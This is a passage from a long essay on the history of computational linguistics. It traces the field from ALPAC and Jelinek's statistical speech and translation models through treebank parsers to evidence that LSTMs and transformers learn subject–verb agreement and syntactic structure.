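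Hirst says the members changed the name to avoid the taint of translation after ALPAC. That can't be the whole reason, because an "unofficial meeting" had already approved the new name in 1963, three years before the report, though others ruled the change out of order because it required a constitutional amendment. Walker, who was president in 1968, mentions a growing belief that the field had to deal with more basic problems first, and an interest in other applications, such as searching documents and analysing literary style. Hays, who had coined the term "computational linguistics", complained in 1960 that his group was "fretting under the MT label". He also sat on ALPAC, so the committee's case for computational linguistics came partly from someone who had wanted the change for years.

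### The Sloan Foundation's hexagon

Linguistics gained a more prominent place in cognitive science through the private Sloan Foundation. Miller persuaded the foundation to look beyond AI, warning that its money would otherwise be spent on computers. The foundation was also sensitive to the charge that it had become part of MIT's endowment, so it welcomed a plan that included more universities. Miller proposed six disciplines. He considered psychology, linguistics and computer science central, and neuroscience, anthropology and philosophy peripheral.

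A committee met once, in Kansas City, to describe the state of the field. Its members soon became unwilling to judge one another's disciplines, so each summarized his or her own. Jay Keyser, who had written the article about bombers and fighters, worked with Miller and Edward Walker to combine the summaries into a report. Its only diagram was a hexagon with a discipline at each corner and lines for the eleven of fifteen possible connections that they thought already existed. Computational linguistics was the line between linguistics and computer science. The foundation accepted the report and gave several universities grants that they had to use to promote communication between disciplines.

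The hexagon shows how the organizers wanted to divide the subject. It is weak evidence that linguistics influenced the programmers, because a line between two fields meant only that some research used the tools of both. By Sparck Jones's account, the programmers were already working independently of linguistics by then.

### Why the idea spread

Military money explains how MIT could employ so many linguists, but not why anyone found them convincing. The Air Force also paid for IBM's translation system, which relied mainly on a dictionary. Some of the money came from outside the armed forces, including the Carnegie Corporation's funding for the Harvard centre where Miller worked with Chomsky. The sponsors' interest in linguistics did not depend on Chomsky's theory. Newmeyer traces military interest back at least to the Second World War, when American linguists persuaded others that their methods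 would help in preparing language manuals for the forces.

The appeal of Chomsky's theory mattered more. Even Minsky compared it to Newton's laws, because it seemed to provide simple rules that were nearly the same in all languages, and Sparck Jones recalled that Chomsky's early work was widely thought exciting. But Chomsky's first interested reader outside a small circle of students was Miller, a psychologist rather than a linguist. MIT Press rejected Chomsky's long 1955 manuscript because its reviewers could not say what field it belonged to, and for years he published in engineering journals instead of linguistics journals.

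At MIT's Research Laboratory of Electronics, linguists worked alongside engineers and people studying the brain in Building 20, a temporary wartime structure with movable walls. There was no linguistics department at first, so the electrical engineering department awarded MIT's first doctorate in linguistics, on Turkish. Working in the laboratory gave Chomsky an audience that the linguistics journals had denied him. But Minsky was never persuaded by Chomsky's ideas, although he was a junior fellow at Harvard in the mid-1950s, as Chomsky had been, and then spent decades at MIT.

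Opposition to behaviourism drew some of these people together. Chomsky remembered a few Harvard graduate students who resisted behaviourism, which he called "kind of like a religion", and psychology students who didn't fit in with Skinner or his colleague S. S. Stevens drifted towards Miller. This opposition explains the interest in linguistics well among psychologists, who needed a respectable way to talk about the mind. It is a less convincing explanation for people trying to translate Russian or search a table of moon rocks, who could write a parser without taking a position on Skinner. Their reasons were mostly practical. In 1951, when Chomsky was still a graduate student, Bar-Hillel had already concluded that a translating machine should analyse syntax.

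## Why did statistics replace hand-written grammars?

Engineers had taken up grammar for practical reasons and dropped it for practical reasons too, starting with those working on speech recognition. IBM started a speech group in 1972. According to *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (Jelinek, 2009), the company feared that customers would run out of uses for faster computers, and recognizing speech would need a lot of computing. Management thought the group would need linguists and lent it three, including Stanley Petrick, who had worked out how to run Chomsky's transformations backwards. Frederick Jelinek, an information theorist, took over the group that summer. As a student at MIT, he had sat in on Chomsky's lectures and wanted to switch to linguistics, but his adviser made him finish his doctorate first.

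### Speech as a noisy signal

Jelinek's group treated speech much as Shannon had treated telegraphy. The speaker has a string of words W in mind, and the voice and the microphone turn it into an acoustic signal A. The machine has to work out which words most probably lie behind the signal. By Bayes' theorem, these are the words that maximize a product of two probabilities:

P(A | W) × P(W)

The first factor, the acoustic model, is the probability that someone saying W would produce the signal A. The second, the language model, is the probability that someone would say W at all. "Recognize speech" sounds much like "wreck a nice beach", so the acoustic model gives them similar scores and the choice between them depends on the language model.

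The language model was easy at first because the group had set all the probabilities itself. Volunteers read sentences from a small artificial grammar, such as "Some matters rejected the radio during the capitol". Around 1978 the group moved on to sentences from IBM's internal correspondence, with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, and needed probabilities for real English. Petrick told his colleagues not to worry, because he would "just make a little grammar", but he never did.

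The group used trigrams instead, predicting each word from the two before it. Most possible trigrams never occur in any sample. If the model gave those a probability of zero, the machine would make a mistake whenever somebody said one. The group therefore mixed three frequencies:

P(word 3 | words 1 and 2) = λ₃ f(word 3 | words 1 and 2) + λ₂ f(word 3 | word 2) + λ₁ f(word 3)

Here f is a frequency in the training text, and the three weights add up to 1. Suppose the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and "the report arrived" never occurs in the text. If "arrived" follows "report" 2 per cent of the time and makes up 0.1 per cent of all words, its probability after "the report" is 0 + 0.006 + 0.0001, or about 0.6 per cent. Chomsky overlooked this kind of smoothing in his 1956 argument against word tables.

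Chomsky wrote in 1969 that the notion of the probability of a sentence was "an entirely useless one". Ney says in *Statistical Approach to ASR and NLP* (2012) that most experts in language processing and AI believed this, but that Jelinek didn't care.

### The remark about linguists

Jelinek is now best known for a joke that exists in several versions. According to the speech researcher Roger Moore, Jelinek said at a 1985 workshop, "Every time we fire a phonetician/linguist, the performance of our system goes up." *Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language* (Popescu-Belis, 2026) gives it as "Whenever I fire a linguist our system performance improves." Jelinek himself recalled a milder version, "Anytime a linguist leaves the group the recognition rate goes up," according to Wikiquote's *Fred Jelinek*, which takes it from a textbook by Daniel Jurafsky and James Martin. He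 dated it to a December 1988 workshop in Wayne, Pennsylvania, but the published proceedings do not include it. *Outsiders' views of the value of linguistics* (Cox, 2010) notes that Jelinek's slides from 2004 also point to a 1988 talk on measuring the quality of grammars.

He may well have made the joke more than once. His own version fits the group's history best, because its three linguists were on loan and went back to their old department around the time the group started working on real English. The system was improving for many reasons in those years, so the joke isn't evidence that linguists had held it back.

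### Translation as decoding

In 1987 the group applied the same formula to translation from French. Given a French sentence F, the program looks for the English sentence E that maximizes P(F | E) × P(E). Jelinek explains that this "pretends that the speaker's mind works in English" and that a translator then produced the French. Warren Weaver had proposed much the same idea in 1949.

It may seem perverse to translate from French by modelling translation into French. The advantage is that neither model has to be very good. These invented figures are for "la maison bleue", with the language model's probabilities given per million:

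| Candidate | Language model | Translation model | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| the blue house | 20 | 0.1 | 2 |
| the house blue | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| the blue car | 30 | 0.0001 | 0.003 |

The translation model slightly prefers the French word order, and the language model slightly prefers cars. Multiplying them gives the right answer.

Brown, Cocke and colleagues (1990), in *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation*, tested how much word order a trigram model can restore by itself. They scrambled 38 English sentences of up to ten words and had the model pick the most probable arrangement of each. It recovered 24 sentences exactly and preserved the meaning of another 8. In one failure, "In our organization research has two missions" became "In our missions research organization has two". The group expected much worse results on longer sentences.

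The translation model needed examples, and Canadian law provided them by requiring parliament's proceedings in both languages. The group obtained about 100 million words of English with the corresponding French, and matched up some three million pairs of sentences by length. But nobody had marked which French word went with which English word. The program had to work that out, and two tiny pairs are enough to show how:

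- la maison / the house
- la fleur / the flower

1. The program starts out ignorant. Each English word is equally likely to produce "la", "maison" or "fleur", so every probability is one third.
2. It shares out the credit for each French word. In the first pair, "la" could come from "the" or from "house", and since their probabilities are equal, each gets half a count. The same goes for "maison". In the second pair, "the" and "flower" get half a count each for "la" and for "fleur".
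3. It adds up the counts. "The" now has one count for "la", half from each pair, and half a count each for "maison" and "fleur". "House" has half a count for "la" and half for "maison".
4. It divides each count by the English word's total. "The" has two counts in all, so its probability of producing "la" is 1 ÷ 2.

The second round repeats the last three steps with the new probabilities. "House" is now twice as likely as "the" to produce "maison", so it gets two thirds of the credit.

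| Translation | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the → la | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| the → maison | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| house → la | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| house → maison | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.57 |

After many rounds, the expectation-maximization method matches "the" with "la" and "house" with "maison" almost every time. Pereira later used the same method to find word classes.

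The 1990 system also learned how many French words each English word tends to produce, and how far words move in translation. From 40,000 sentence pairs, it found that "not" usually produces two words, most often "ne" and "pas". It also gave "bravo" a probability of 0.992 as the French for "hear", because English-speaking members of parliament shout "Hear, hear!" where French speakers shout "Bravo!"

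For the translation test, the group limited the vocabulary to 1,000 English words and 1,700 French ones and gave the program 73 new sentences. Only 5 per cent of its translations matched the official ones exactly, but the group judged 48 per cent acceptable. Another 37 per cent were ungrammatical, such as "You need of the whole benefits available" for "You need all the help you can get". Correcting the output took 776 keystrokes, compared with 1,916 for typing the official translations.

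These results are modest, and the people who built the system graded them without comparing it with a program that used rules. In 1993 Peter Brown and three colleagues published the full mathematics as a series of five models, the simplest of which works like the example above. They trained the models on about 1.8 million sentence pairs, but mostly reported which words the models matched rather than how well they translated. In government tests the same year, IBM's system scored somewhat higher for fluency than Systran, an established system built on rules and dictionaries, but lower for preserving meaning.

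The first reactions were hostile. An anonymous reviewer for a 1988 computational linguistics conference rejected the group's paper, writing that everyone had recognized Weaver's approach as mistaken by 1950 and that "the crude force of computers is not science".

### Text, tests and the cost of rules

Brown and colleagues thought that Weaver's approach had failed for lack of computing power and machine-readable text, regardless of the theoretical objections. By 1990, computers were 100,000 times as fast as in 1950. In her 2004 lecture *Some Points in a Time*, Spärck Jones likewise attributed the revival of statistics in the early 1990s to more text and more powerful machines. Researchers no longer had to punch texts onto cards, because publishers, companies and parliaments now produced much of their text on computers.

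Popescu-Belis describes the cost of rule-based translation systems as very high, and Millière writes that hand-written rules often failed when people varied their wording. To add a language, a team using rules had to write another grammar, while a statistical team could run the same program on new text. That advantage depended on having the text, and few pairs of languages have anything like the Canadian parliamentary proceedings.

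Researchers also began to judge each other's work differently. From the late 1980s the American defence research agency, DARPA, gave competing teams the same training data and scored their systems on material they hadn't seen. It scored speech recognizers, for example, by word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. A system that transcribes "the dog chased the cat" as "the dog chased a cat" has an error rate of one in five. The TREC evaluations, which began in 1992, tested document search programs in a similar way and enlarged the test collections from thousands of documents to millions.

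Shared tests suited statistical systems because a program can adjust its probabilities to improve a score, while a grammarian has to find out which rule caused an error. The tests also exposed systems that worked only on examples their makers had chosen, as many of the meaning-based programs of the 1970s had. Sparck Jones said in 1994 that the field had "gained enormously" from evaluation. But the statistical successes she listed were in shallow tasks such as document retrieval. Tasks that required deeper analysis still needed a lot of manual work for each application.

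In the *Introduction* to a collection on combining rules with statistics, Sparck Jones, Gazdar and Needham (2000) listed what text researchers had learned from speech researchers over 15 years. Text researchers had learned, among other things, that probabilistic systems often beat purely symbolic ones, that finite-state methods are useful despite forty years of linguistics teaching to the contrary, and that "it makes sense to measure performance". For what speech researchers had learned from text researchers, they wrote "Not enough to list, it appears", but added that speech researchers were by then looking for help from linguistics.

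### Grammar from hand-drawn trees

Jelinek's group had never been content with trigrams, and its members were "sure" (the ironic quotation marks are Jelinek's) that a grammatical approach would be better. They tried adding parts of speech, such as noun and verb, to the language model, but were disappointed that this didn't help. They still wanted a grammar, but one learned from data, so in 1987 they commissioned the University of Lancaster in England to build a *treebank*, a collection of sentences with their phrase structure marked. Jelinek wanted quantity above all. He preferred intelligent native speakers to linguists as annotators, and trusted that their mistakes would cancel out.

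Most researchers came to use the Penn Treebank, which Mitchell Marcus and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania described in 1993. It contained over four million words of American English marked with their parts of speech, and trees for a large part of the text. Its best-known section is about a million words from the *Wall Street Journal*. To save time, a parser with hand-written rules produced a first draft of each tree, and annotators corrected it.

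The simplest way to learn a grammar from a treebank is to count. If a tenth of all verb phrases in the trees consist of a verb, a noun phrase and a prepositional phrase such as "with the ball", that rule gets a probability of 0.1. The probability of a tree is the product of the probabilities of its rules. This gives the parser a way to choose between the two trees for "the dog chased the cat with the ball". Again with invented figures:

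- If the dog has the ball, the verb phrase consists of a verb, a noun phrase and a prepositional phrase (0.1).
- If the cat has the ball, the verb phrase consists of a verb and a noun phrase (0.4), and that noun phrase consists of a smaller noun phrase and a prepositional phrase (0.2). The product is 0.08.

All the other rules are the same in both trees, so the parser links the ball to the dog. Probabilities let parsers rank possible trees, which the parsers of the early 1960s could not do. But this parser would make the same choice in "the dog chased the cat with the white paws", because it uses only grammatical categories. Better parsers also counted how often particular words go together, such as "cat" and a phrase with "paws" that describes it.

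To compare parsers, a committee organized by Ezra Black of IBM devised a measure called PARSEVAL. It asks what proportion of the parser's phrases are in the hand-drawn tree, and what proportion of the phrases in the hand-drawn tree the parser found. On *Wall Street Journal* sentences held back from training, the average of the two, counting a phrase as correct only if its label was right, rose quickly:

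| Year | Parser | Phrases correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | David Magerman's SPATTER | about 84% |
| 1997 | Michael Collins's parser | about 88% |
| 2000 | Eugene Charniak's parser | about 90% |

A newspaper sentence contains many phrases, so even at 90 per cent accuracy most trees had at least one mistake. Neural networks have since passed 95 per cent. Magerman made the fairest comparison with the older approach, finding that SPATTER did significantly better on computer manuals than a parser based on a grammar that IBM's grammarian had written for those manuals. Charniak, who had earlier worked with logic, said that he and many others had taken a "false track" in believing that logic was the mathematics behind computational linguistics (Brown University, 2011).

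These parsers still relied on a good deal of linguistics. The people who annotated their training data followed a long manual on what counts as a phrase, so people still supplied the categories, though they no longer wrote the rules. The trees were essentially those of phrase structure, Chomsky's second model. The Penn Treebank also marked where a phrase had moved from, an idea similar to his transformations, but most parsers discarded those marks.

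### What kind of success?

At a 2011 symposium for MIT's 150th anniversary, the psychologist Steven Pinker asked Chomsky about the turn to statistics. Chomsky replied that much of this work counts approximating "unanalyzed data" as success, a notion he called new in the history of science (MIT, *Brains, Minds and Machines*, 2011). He compared it to filming swarms of bees. With enough video and statistics, he said, someone could predict the next swarm better than a bee scientist can. The bee scientist wouldn't care, because the scientist wants to find out how bees communicate and runs experiments to do so, such as making bees fly to an island to see whether they leave a trail of scent.

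Chomsky did acknowledge that some methods succeed by combining statistics with facts about language. In the 1950s he assumed that learners could find word boundaries in continuous speech by noticing where the next sound becomes hard to predict. Charles Yang later showed that in English this method mostly finds syllables. It works much better if learners also assume that each word has one main stress.

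Peter Norvig, then director of research at Google, published a long reply to Chomsky within weeks. In *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, he agreed that engineering success is not the goal of science, but argued that it is "evidence (but not proof)" of a scientifically successful model. Norvig wrote that science needs both facts and theories, and that Chomsky had pushed too far towards theory. He also argued that probabilities can correct a theory, using the spelling rule "i before e except after c" as an example. Counts from a large body of text show that "ie" is more common than "ei" even after c, as in "science", "society" and "ancient". The counts are less elegant than the rule but describe English better.

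Chomsky's bee example is a fair criticism of trigram models, which don't explain how people choose their words. It is less fair to the translation models, which contain hidden quantities, such as the number of French words that "not" produces. What they learned about "ne" and "pas" is true and was not marked in the data. But it is a fact about French and English texts, and it doesn't show what happens in a translator's head, which is the sort of thing Chomsky wanted to know. Norvig's spelling example has the same limit, since counting "ie" and "ei" doesn't show how anyone learns to spell.

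The linguist Steven Abney had made a better case in 1996 for statistics within linguistics itself. One of his examples, "the a are of I", looks like nonsense but is a grammatical noun phrase, because an are is a unit of area and letters can serve as labels, as on a plan of lettered plots. A grammar that only accepts or rejects strings has to accept the phrase and can't explain why readers don't see its structure. A grammar with weights can explain this, since every step in that analysis is improbable. Abney also pointed out that children do not switch from one grammar to the next overnight, and that languages change over generations as one form slowly becomes more common than another. Weighted grammars can describe these gradual changes, and because they are still grammars, someone who believes that language structure reveals how minds work could hold that speakers have a weighted grammar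 in their minds.

Kenneth Church, who had helped lead the statistical revival, came to worry that it had succeeded too well. He belonged to the group that started a small workshop on large text collections in 1993, and in *A Pendulum Swung Too Far* (Church, 2011) he recalled that "all we wanted was a seat at the table". By 2011, he thought, students were learning statistical methods without the old arguments against them. Chomsky had been right that models with a short memory, such as n-gram models, miss dependencies between distant words, and engineers who had never heard the argument would run into the problem unprepared. Church also expected translation programs to use increasingly rich linguistic representations, but within a few years neural networks took over translation without such representations. His point about distant words held up better, since the networks that replaced n-gram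 models can use much more context.

### What the change counts against

By the 2000s, the leading speech recognizers and many of the best translation programs worked without a hand-written grammar. Even in parsing, where the output is grammatical structure, programs that learned from examples had overtaken those with hand-written rules. This is strong evidence against the engineering claim. A defender could answer it only for parsers, by pointing out that treebank annotators put their knowledge of grammar into the trees the parsers learned from. The Canadian proceedings used to train translation programs had no such trees.

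The evidence claim is about speakers, and the statistical systems did not learn or work as speakers do. Children do not learn from three million sentences paired with translations. The engineers were trying to lower error rates, and did not ask whether their programs made the mistakes people make or slowed down where people slow down. Popescu-Belis finds it hard to see any analogy between a table of word sequences and human linguistic ability. The switch to statistics did weaken the argument by elimination for the evidence claim in Chomsky's review of Skinner, because it showed that statistics could do more than he had allowed. But trigram models still could not handle agreement between distant words, so they were not serious rivals to a mental grammar.

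The medium claim is about reasoning, and these programs did not reason. A program could correctly translate "all owls hunt" and "this bird is an owl" into French without inferring that the bird hunts.

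## Do neural networks build sentence structure without being given rules?

The neural network, which came from psychology, was a more serious rival to the mental grammar than the trigram. It consists of simple connected units and learns through small changes in the strengths of their connections. In *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986), the psychologists Rumelhart and McClelland described a network that learned to turn "walk" into "walked" and "come" into "came".

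Rumelhart and McClelland chose the past tense because it was a favourite example of a rule in the mind. Children first say "came" and "went" correctly. Later, many say "comed" and "goed", and if an experimenter invents the verb "rick", they tend to say that someone "ricked" yesterday. Eventually "came" and "went" return. The usual explanation was that the child has discovered the rule of adding -ed and at first applies it too widely. Rumelhart and McClelland proposed that the child's speech follows the rule without the rule being written anywhere in the child's head. They compared this to a honeycomb, whose regular shape can be described by a rule but comes from balls of wax pressing against each other.

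### The past-tense network

The network had 460 input units for the sounds of the verb and 460 output units for the sounds of its past tense, with every input connected to every output. Each unit stood for a pattern in three neighbouring sounds, such as a vowel between two consonants of a certain type. The program broke "came" into three overlapping triples: start-k-a, k-a-m and a-m-end.

An output unit adds up the strengths of its connections from the active input units, and the higher the total, the more likely it is to switch on. If the unit stays off when it should be on, the program strengthens those connections by one step. If it comes on when it should be off, the program weakens them by one step, and if it is correct, the program leaves them unchanged.

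Rumelhart and McClelland used a toy network with eight inputs and eight outputs to show how a rule and an exception can share the same connections. Each input pattern had one unit from 1 to 3, one from 4 to 6, and either 7 or 8. The rule was to keep the first two units and swap 7 with 8, so 2-5-8 became 2-5-7. The only exception was 1-4-7, which stayed the same. After 20 rounds of training on these two examples, the network got each output unit right about 90 per cent of the time. They then added the other 16 patterns, all regular. Because regular patterns now far outnumbered the exception, the network started turning 1-4-7 into 1-4-8, the equivalent of saying "comed" instead of "came". After 500 rounds, it got nearly everything right, including the exception.

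The full network went through the same stages. Rumelhart and McClelland first trained it on ten common verbs, eight of them irregular. After ten rounds, they added 410 more, about four fifths of them regular. The scores for the common irregular verbs fell at once, and for about 20 rounds forms like "gived" were stronger than forms like "gave", before the correct forms recovered.

The final test used 86 verbs that the network had not been trained on. For 48 of the 72 regular verbs, the correct past tense was its only strong response, and for another 12 it was one of several strong responses. The network had also learned some of the patterns among irregular verbs, since it produced both "clinged" and "clung" for "cling", but it produced "membled" as a past tense of "mail".

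### What Pinker and Prince found

In their 1988 reply, *On Language and Connectionism*, Pinker and Prince called the network a "tour de force" but criticized it in detail. Some of their objections concern the triples. Oykangand, an Australian language, has the words "albal" (straight) and "albalbal" (ramrod straight), which break into the same set of triples, so the network could not distinguish them. "Slit" and "silt" have no triples in common, although they sound alike. No known language forms words by reversal, yet the network could learn to reverse every word, turning "pit" into "tip", as easily as it could learn to leave every word unchanged.

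Other objections would also apply to other ways of coding sounds. The network maps sounds directly to sounds, with no representation of words. "Break" and "brake" sound the same, so it must give them the same past tense, although people say "broke" and "braked". It also treats the three pronunciations of -ed, as in "kicked", "slugged" and "patted", as facts about the past tense. Pinker and Prince pointed out that English uses the same three endings, chosen in the same way, to make adjectives from nouns, as in "hooked", "long-nosed" and "one-handed". A grammar can state the pattern once, whereas a network trained on past tenses would have to learn it again for the adjectives.

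Pinker and Prince also rejected the network as an explanation of why children say "comed". The network began making such errors when Rumelhart and McClelland suddenly added 410 verbs to its training, and they admitted that this schedule exaggerated how abruptly a child's vocabulary changes. The network's most striking resemblance to children therefore depended a good deal on the order in which they introduced the verbs.

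These criticisms are convincing about the 1986 network but less so about networks in general, since a designer can replace the triples and add units for word meanings. The dispute went on for decades without a clear winner. Pinker came to argue that people store irregular forms in an associative memory, much like a network, and use a rule for regular ones. McClelland and Patterson continued to question whether the rule was needed.

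### John loves Mary

Also in 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made a broader argument about thought, and so about the medium claim. Nobody seems able to think that John loves Mary without also being able to think that Mary loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn called this property systematicity and argued that a theory of the mind has to explain it.

If a thought is an inner sentence with separate symbols for John, loving and Mary, then someone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, because they already have the parts and a way of combining them. A network could have one unit for the whole thought that John loves Mary and no unit for the reverse. A designer could train it on both, but then the two abilities would go together because of the designer's choice of examples, and the network's design wouldn't explain why they always go together in people. If the network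 instead developed separate symbols that it could recombine, Fodor and Pylyshyn would say that the explanation lay in the symbols and that the network was only the hardware they ran on.

*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) describes two common replies. Some critics built specialized networks that were more systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn thought possible, and others argued that people are less systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed. Symbols alone don't guarantee systematicity either, because a set of rules could allow "John" only before the verb. The symbolic theory has to assume suitable rules, much as the network's designer has to choose suitable examples.

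### Elman's networks

Jeffrey Elman, at the University of California, San Diego, answered such arguments with demonstrations. His network read one word at a time and predicted the next. After each word, it copied the activity of its middle layer and fed the copy back in with the following word, so it kept some trace of earlier words. Unlike a trigram model, it had no fixed limit on how far back that trace could reach.

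In 1990 Elman trained a network to predict the next word in short artificial sentences. Each word was an arbitrary code that contained no information about its meaning or category. When he compared the middle layer's activity for different words, the nouns formed one group and the verbs another, with animate nouns separate from inanimate ones. The network had formed these groups because they helped it make its predictions.

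In 1991 Elman trained a network on a miniature language with relative clauses, as in "boys who Mary chases feed cats". After "chases", the network has to predict the plural "feed", because the verb's subject is "boys". As Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg note in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (2016), Elman found that the network could learn this language only under very specific conditions, though later researchers questioned some of his conclusions. He had also generated the language from his own grammar, so whether a network could find the same kind of structure in ordinary text remained an open question for a long time.

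### The keys to the cabinet

Linzen and colleagues tested this with sentences such as "the keys to the cabinet are on the table". A program that makes the verb agree with the nearest noun will choose "is". To choose "are", a program must ignore the distractor "cabinet" and find the subject, "keys". The verb's form depends on the sentence's structure rather than the order of its nouns.

The researchers used a 50-unit LSTM, a descendant of Elman's network with gates that control what it keeps and forgets. They trained it on about 121,500 sentence beginnings from Wikipedia, each labeled with whether the next verb was singular or plural, and tested it on more than a million others. For comparison, they trained one network that saw only the nouns and another that learned only to predict the next word.

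| Network | Errors on all sentences | Errors on the hardest sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Learned singular or plural from full text | 0.83% | 17.6% with four distractors |
| Learned singular or plural from nouns alone | 4.2% | up to 84% with four distractors |
| Learned to predict the next word | 6.78% | more than random guessing would make |

The middle row shows why a high overall score is little evidence that a network has learned sentence structure. In most sentences the subject is close to the verb, so a network can get about 95 per cent of them right without any information about structure. The first network's results on the hard sentences make clear that it had learned something more.

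The network that predicted words had not learned agreement, and a much larger one from Google, trained on a billion words, did little better. With a single distractor, it was wrong 28.5 per cent of the time. Linzen and colleagues concluded that networks could not learn agreement from predicting words alone and needed more direct teaching.

That conclusion lasted about two years. *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020) describes a 2018 study in which Kristina Gulordava and colleagues trained LSTMs only to predict the next word, then compared the probabilities the networks gave to the singular and plural forms of the verb. The networks were highly accurate in English, Hebrew, Italian and Russian. They also did fairly well on nonsense sentences similar to "colorless green ideas", where they could not use meaning to identify the subject.

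Since then, transformers have replaced LSTMs in nearly all language models. A transformer can draw directly on any earlier word instead of carrying everything forward in one summary. On four sets of simple agreement tests, *Explain-then-Process* (2025) reports scores between 98 and 100 per cent. Memorizing common word pairs such as "keys are" might account for some of this success. *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026) controls for this by replacing the subjects with the invented nouns "wug" and "wugs" and putting up to three distractors before the verb. It finds that models go beyond remembered combinations.

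Transformers still make mistakes, some of them similar to people's. People choose the wrong verb more often when the distractor is plural, like "cabinets" in "the key to the cabinets are". *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (2026) tested many transformers on similar phrases about slogans on posters. All of them preferred the correct verb, but after a singular subject, a plural distractor made the wrong verb roughly five times as probable (lowering its surprisal by about 2.4 bits). The effect was much smaller with a plural subject and a singular distractor.

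*Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) suggests that such failures may mean models rely on narrower patterns and surface shortcuts rather than a general rule of agreement. That may be true, but the errors alone cannot establish it, because people make them too. Chomsky would attribute a speaker's errors to performance. Anyone who accepts that explanation for people needs a further reason to reject it for a network, such as evidence about what happens inside the network.

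### Looking for trees

Linzen and colleagues had already examined the units in their small LSTM. In phrases like "the toys of the boy", where the next verb should agree with "toys", one unit tracked whether the first noun was singular or plural. In "the toys that the boy", where the next verb should agree with "boy", the same unit reset at "that" and tracked the number of "boy" instead. In longer phrases, the unit gradually lost this information.

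Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for whole trees. Their trees link words directly to each other instead of grouping them into phrases. Leaving out the articles, "the keys to the cabinet rattle" looks like this:

```
rattle
└── keys
    └── to
        └── cabinet
```

"Cabinet" is next to "rattle" in the sentence but three links away in the tree, while "keys" is one link away. The tree distances between all pairs of words are enough to rebuild the tree, because any two words at distance 1 are directly linked.

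Inside a network, each word in a sentence is a long list of numbers, which one can treat as a position in space. Hewitt and Manning asked whether some view of that space shows the distances in the tree. Their probe, a simple model trained to read a property out of a network's internal activity, calculates:

distance² = (B(h₁ − h₂))ᵀ (B(h₁ − h₂))

Here h₁ and h₂ are the lists of numbers for two words. The probe subtracts one list from the other and multiplies the result by B, a table of weights that keeps some combinations of the numbers and discards the rest. It then squares each resulting number and adds the squares. Training adjusts B, but not the network, to bring this sum as close as possible to the number of links between the two words.

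Suppose B reduces the four words to these invented positions: rattle (0, 0, 0), keys (1, 0, 0), to (1, 1, 0) and cabinet (1, 1, 1).

| Words | Difference | Sum of squares | Links in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| keys, rattle | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| to, rattle | (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| cabinet, rattle | (1, 1, 1) | 3 | 3 |
| cabinet, keys | (0, 1, 1) | 2 | 2 |

The match is exact here because each link is at right angles to the others. Ordinary distances would not match, since "cabinet" would be only √3, or about 1.7, from "rattle" instead of 3.

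Hewitt and Manning tried the probe on BERT, a transformer that Google had trained mainly to fill in missing words. On sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, it recovered up to 82.5 per cent of the links. Linking each word to the next recovered 48.9 per cent, and a probe on a layer with random, untrained connections recovered 59.8 per cent. The trees took up only a small part of BERT's representation, since the probe worked as well with 64 to 128 dimensions as with all 1,024.

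Although BERT was trained without syntax trees, the probe was trained on a treebank, a collection of sentences labeled with their trees. A blog post on the work, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, points out that a probe is only an indirect test, because it shows whether this kind of probe can extract the information. The network may not use that information. Similarly, someone might be able to work out the year each patient was admitted from a hospital's file numbers, even if no doctor ever reads them that way.

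Probes also make mistakes. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a related probe tends to link a verb to a nearby noun that isn't its subject if the two match in number, and that its accuracy falls as more phrases separate subject and verb. It is hard to tell whether the network represents these sentences incorrectly or the probe misreads them.

### Changing the activity

Researchers can test what a network uses by disabling parts of it. In 2019 Yair Lakretz and colleagues took the English LSTM from Gulordava's study and disabled its 1,300 units one at a time. Most of them made little difference to agreement across a distractor, but two mattered a great deal. One encoded that the subject was singular and the other that it was plural, and each stored this information until the verb arrived. These units do much the same job as the registers Woods designed for his parser,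 but the LSTM developed them while learning to predict words.

In 2021, Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues ran a similar experiment on BERT, using sentences such as "the skater that the officers love ___ happy". The missing verb should be "is", because the relative clause has ended and the verb belongs to "skater". When the researchers shifted BERT's activity at the gap towards the pattern typical of words inside a relative clause, BERT became more likely to choose "are", as though the verb belonged to "officers". Shifting the activity the other way reduced such errors. The information about clauses therefore affected BERT's choice of words in the direction that English grammar predicts.

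Other experiments justified the doubts about probes. Also in 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues removed particular kinds of grammatical information from BERT's activity and measured how much worse it got at predicting words. They found that how easily a probe could find a property was a poor guide to how much BERT depended on it.

Most of this work concerns links between words or the edges of clauses. The best recent evidence that networks group words into phrases comes from their behaviour. Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, cites a 2025 study by Wei Liu, Ming Xiang and Nai Ding. The researchers showed people and language models one example of a sentence with some words deleted, and asked them to do the same to a new sentence. Both tended to delete whole phrases, and the researchers could reconstruct phrase-structure trees from the deletions. The study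 didn't use a probe trained on trees, so the phrase structure can't have come from one.

### Grammatical or just likely?

A system could handle sentence structure well and still be unable to tell an ungrammatical sentence from an unlikely one. Critics have argued that language models can't make this distinction because they learn only probabilities. Wang and colleagues looked for evidence of it in the models' internal activity.

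Wang and colleagues took 50,000 sentences and damaged a copy of each by inserting random words, deleting words or shuffling five neighbouring words. A simple probe learned to tell the originals from the damaged copies using a language model's activity at the end of each sentence. They then tested the probe on examples written or judged by people, which contain much subtler mistakes. On the English tests, it separated good sentences from bad ones better than the model's own probabilities did.

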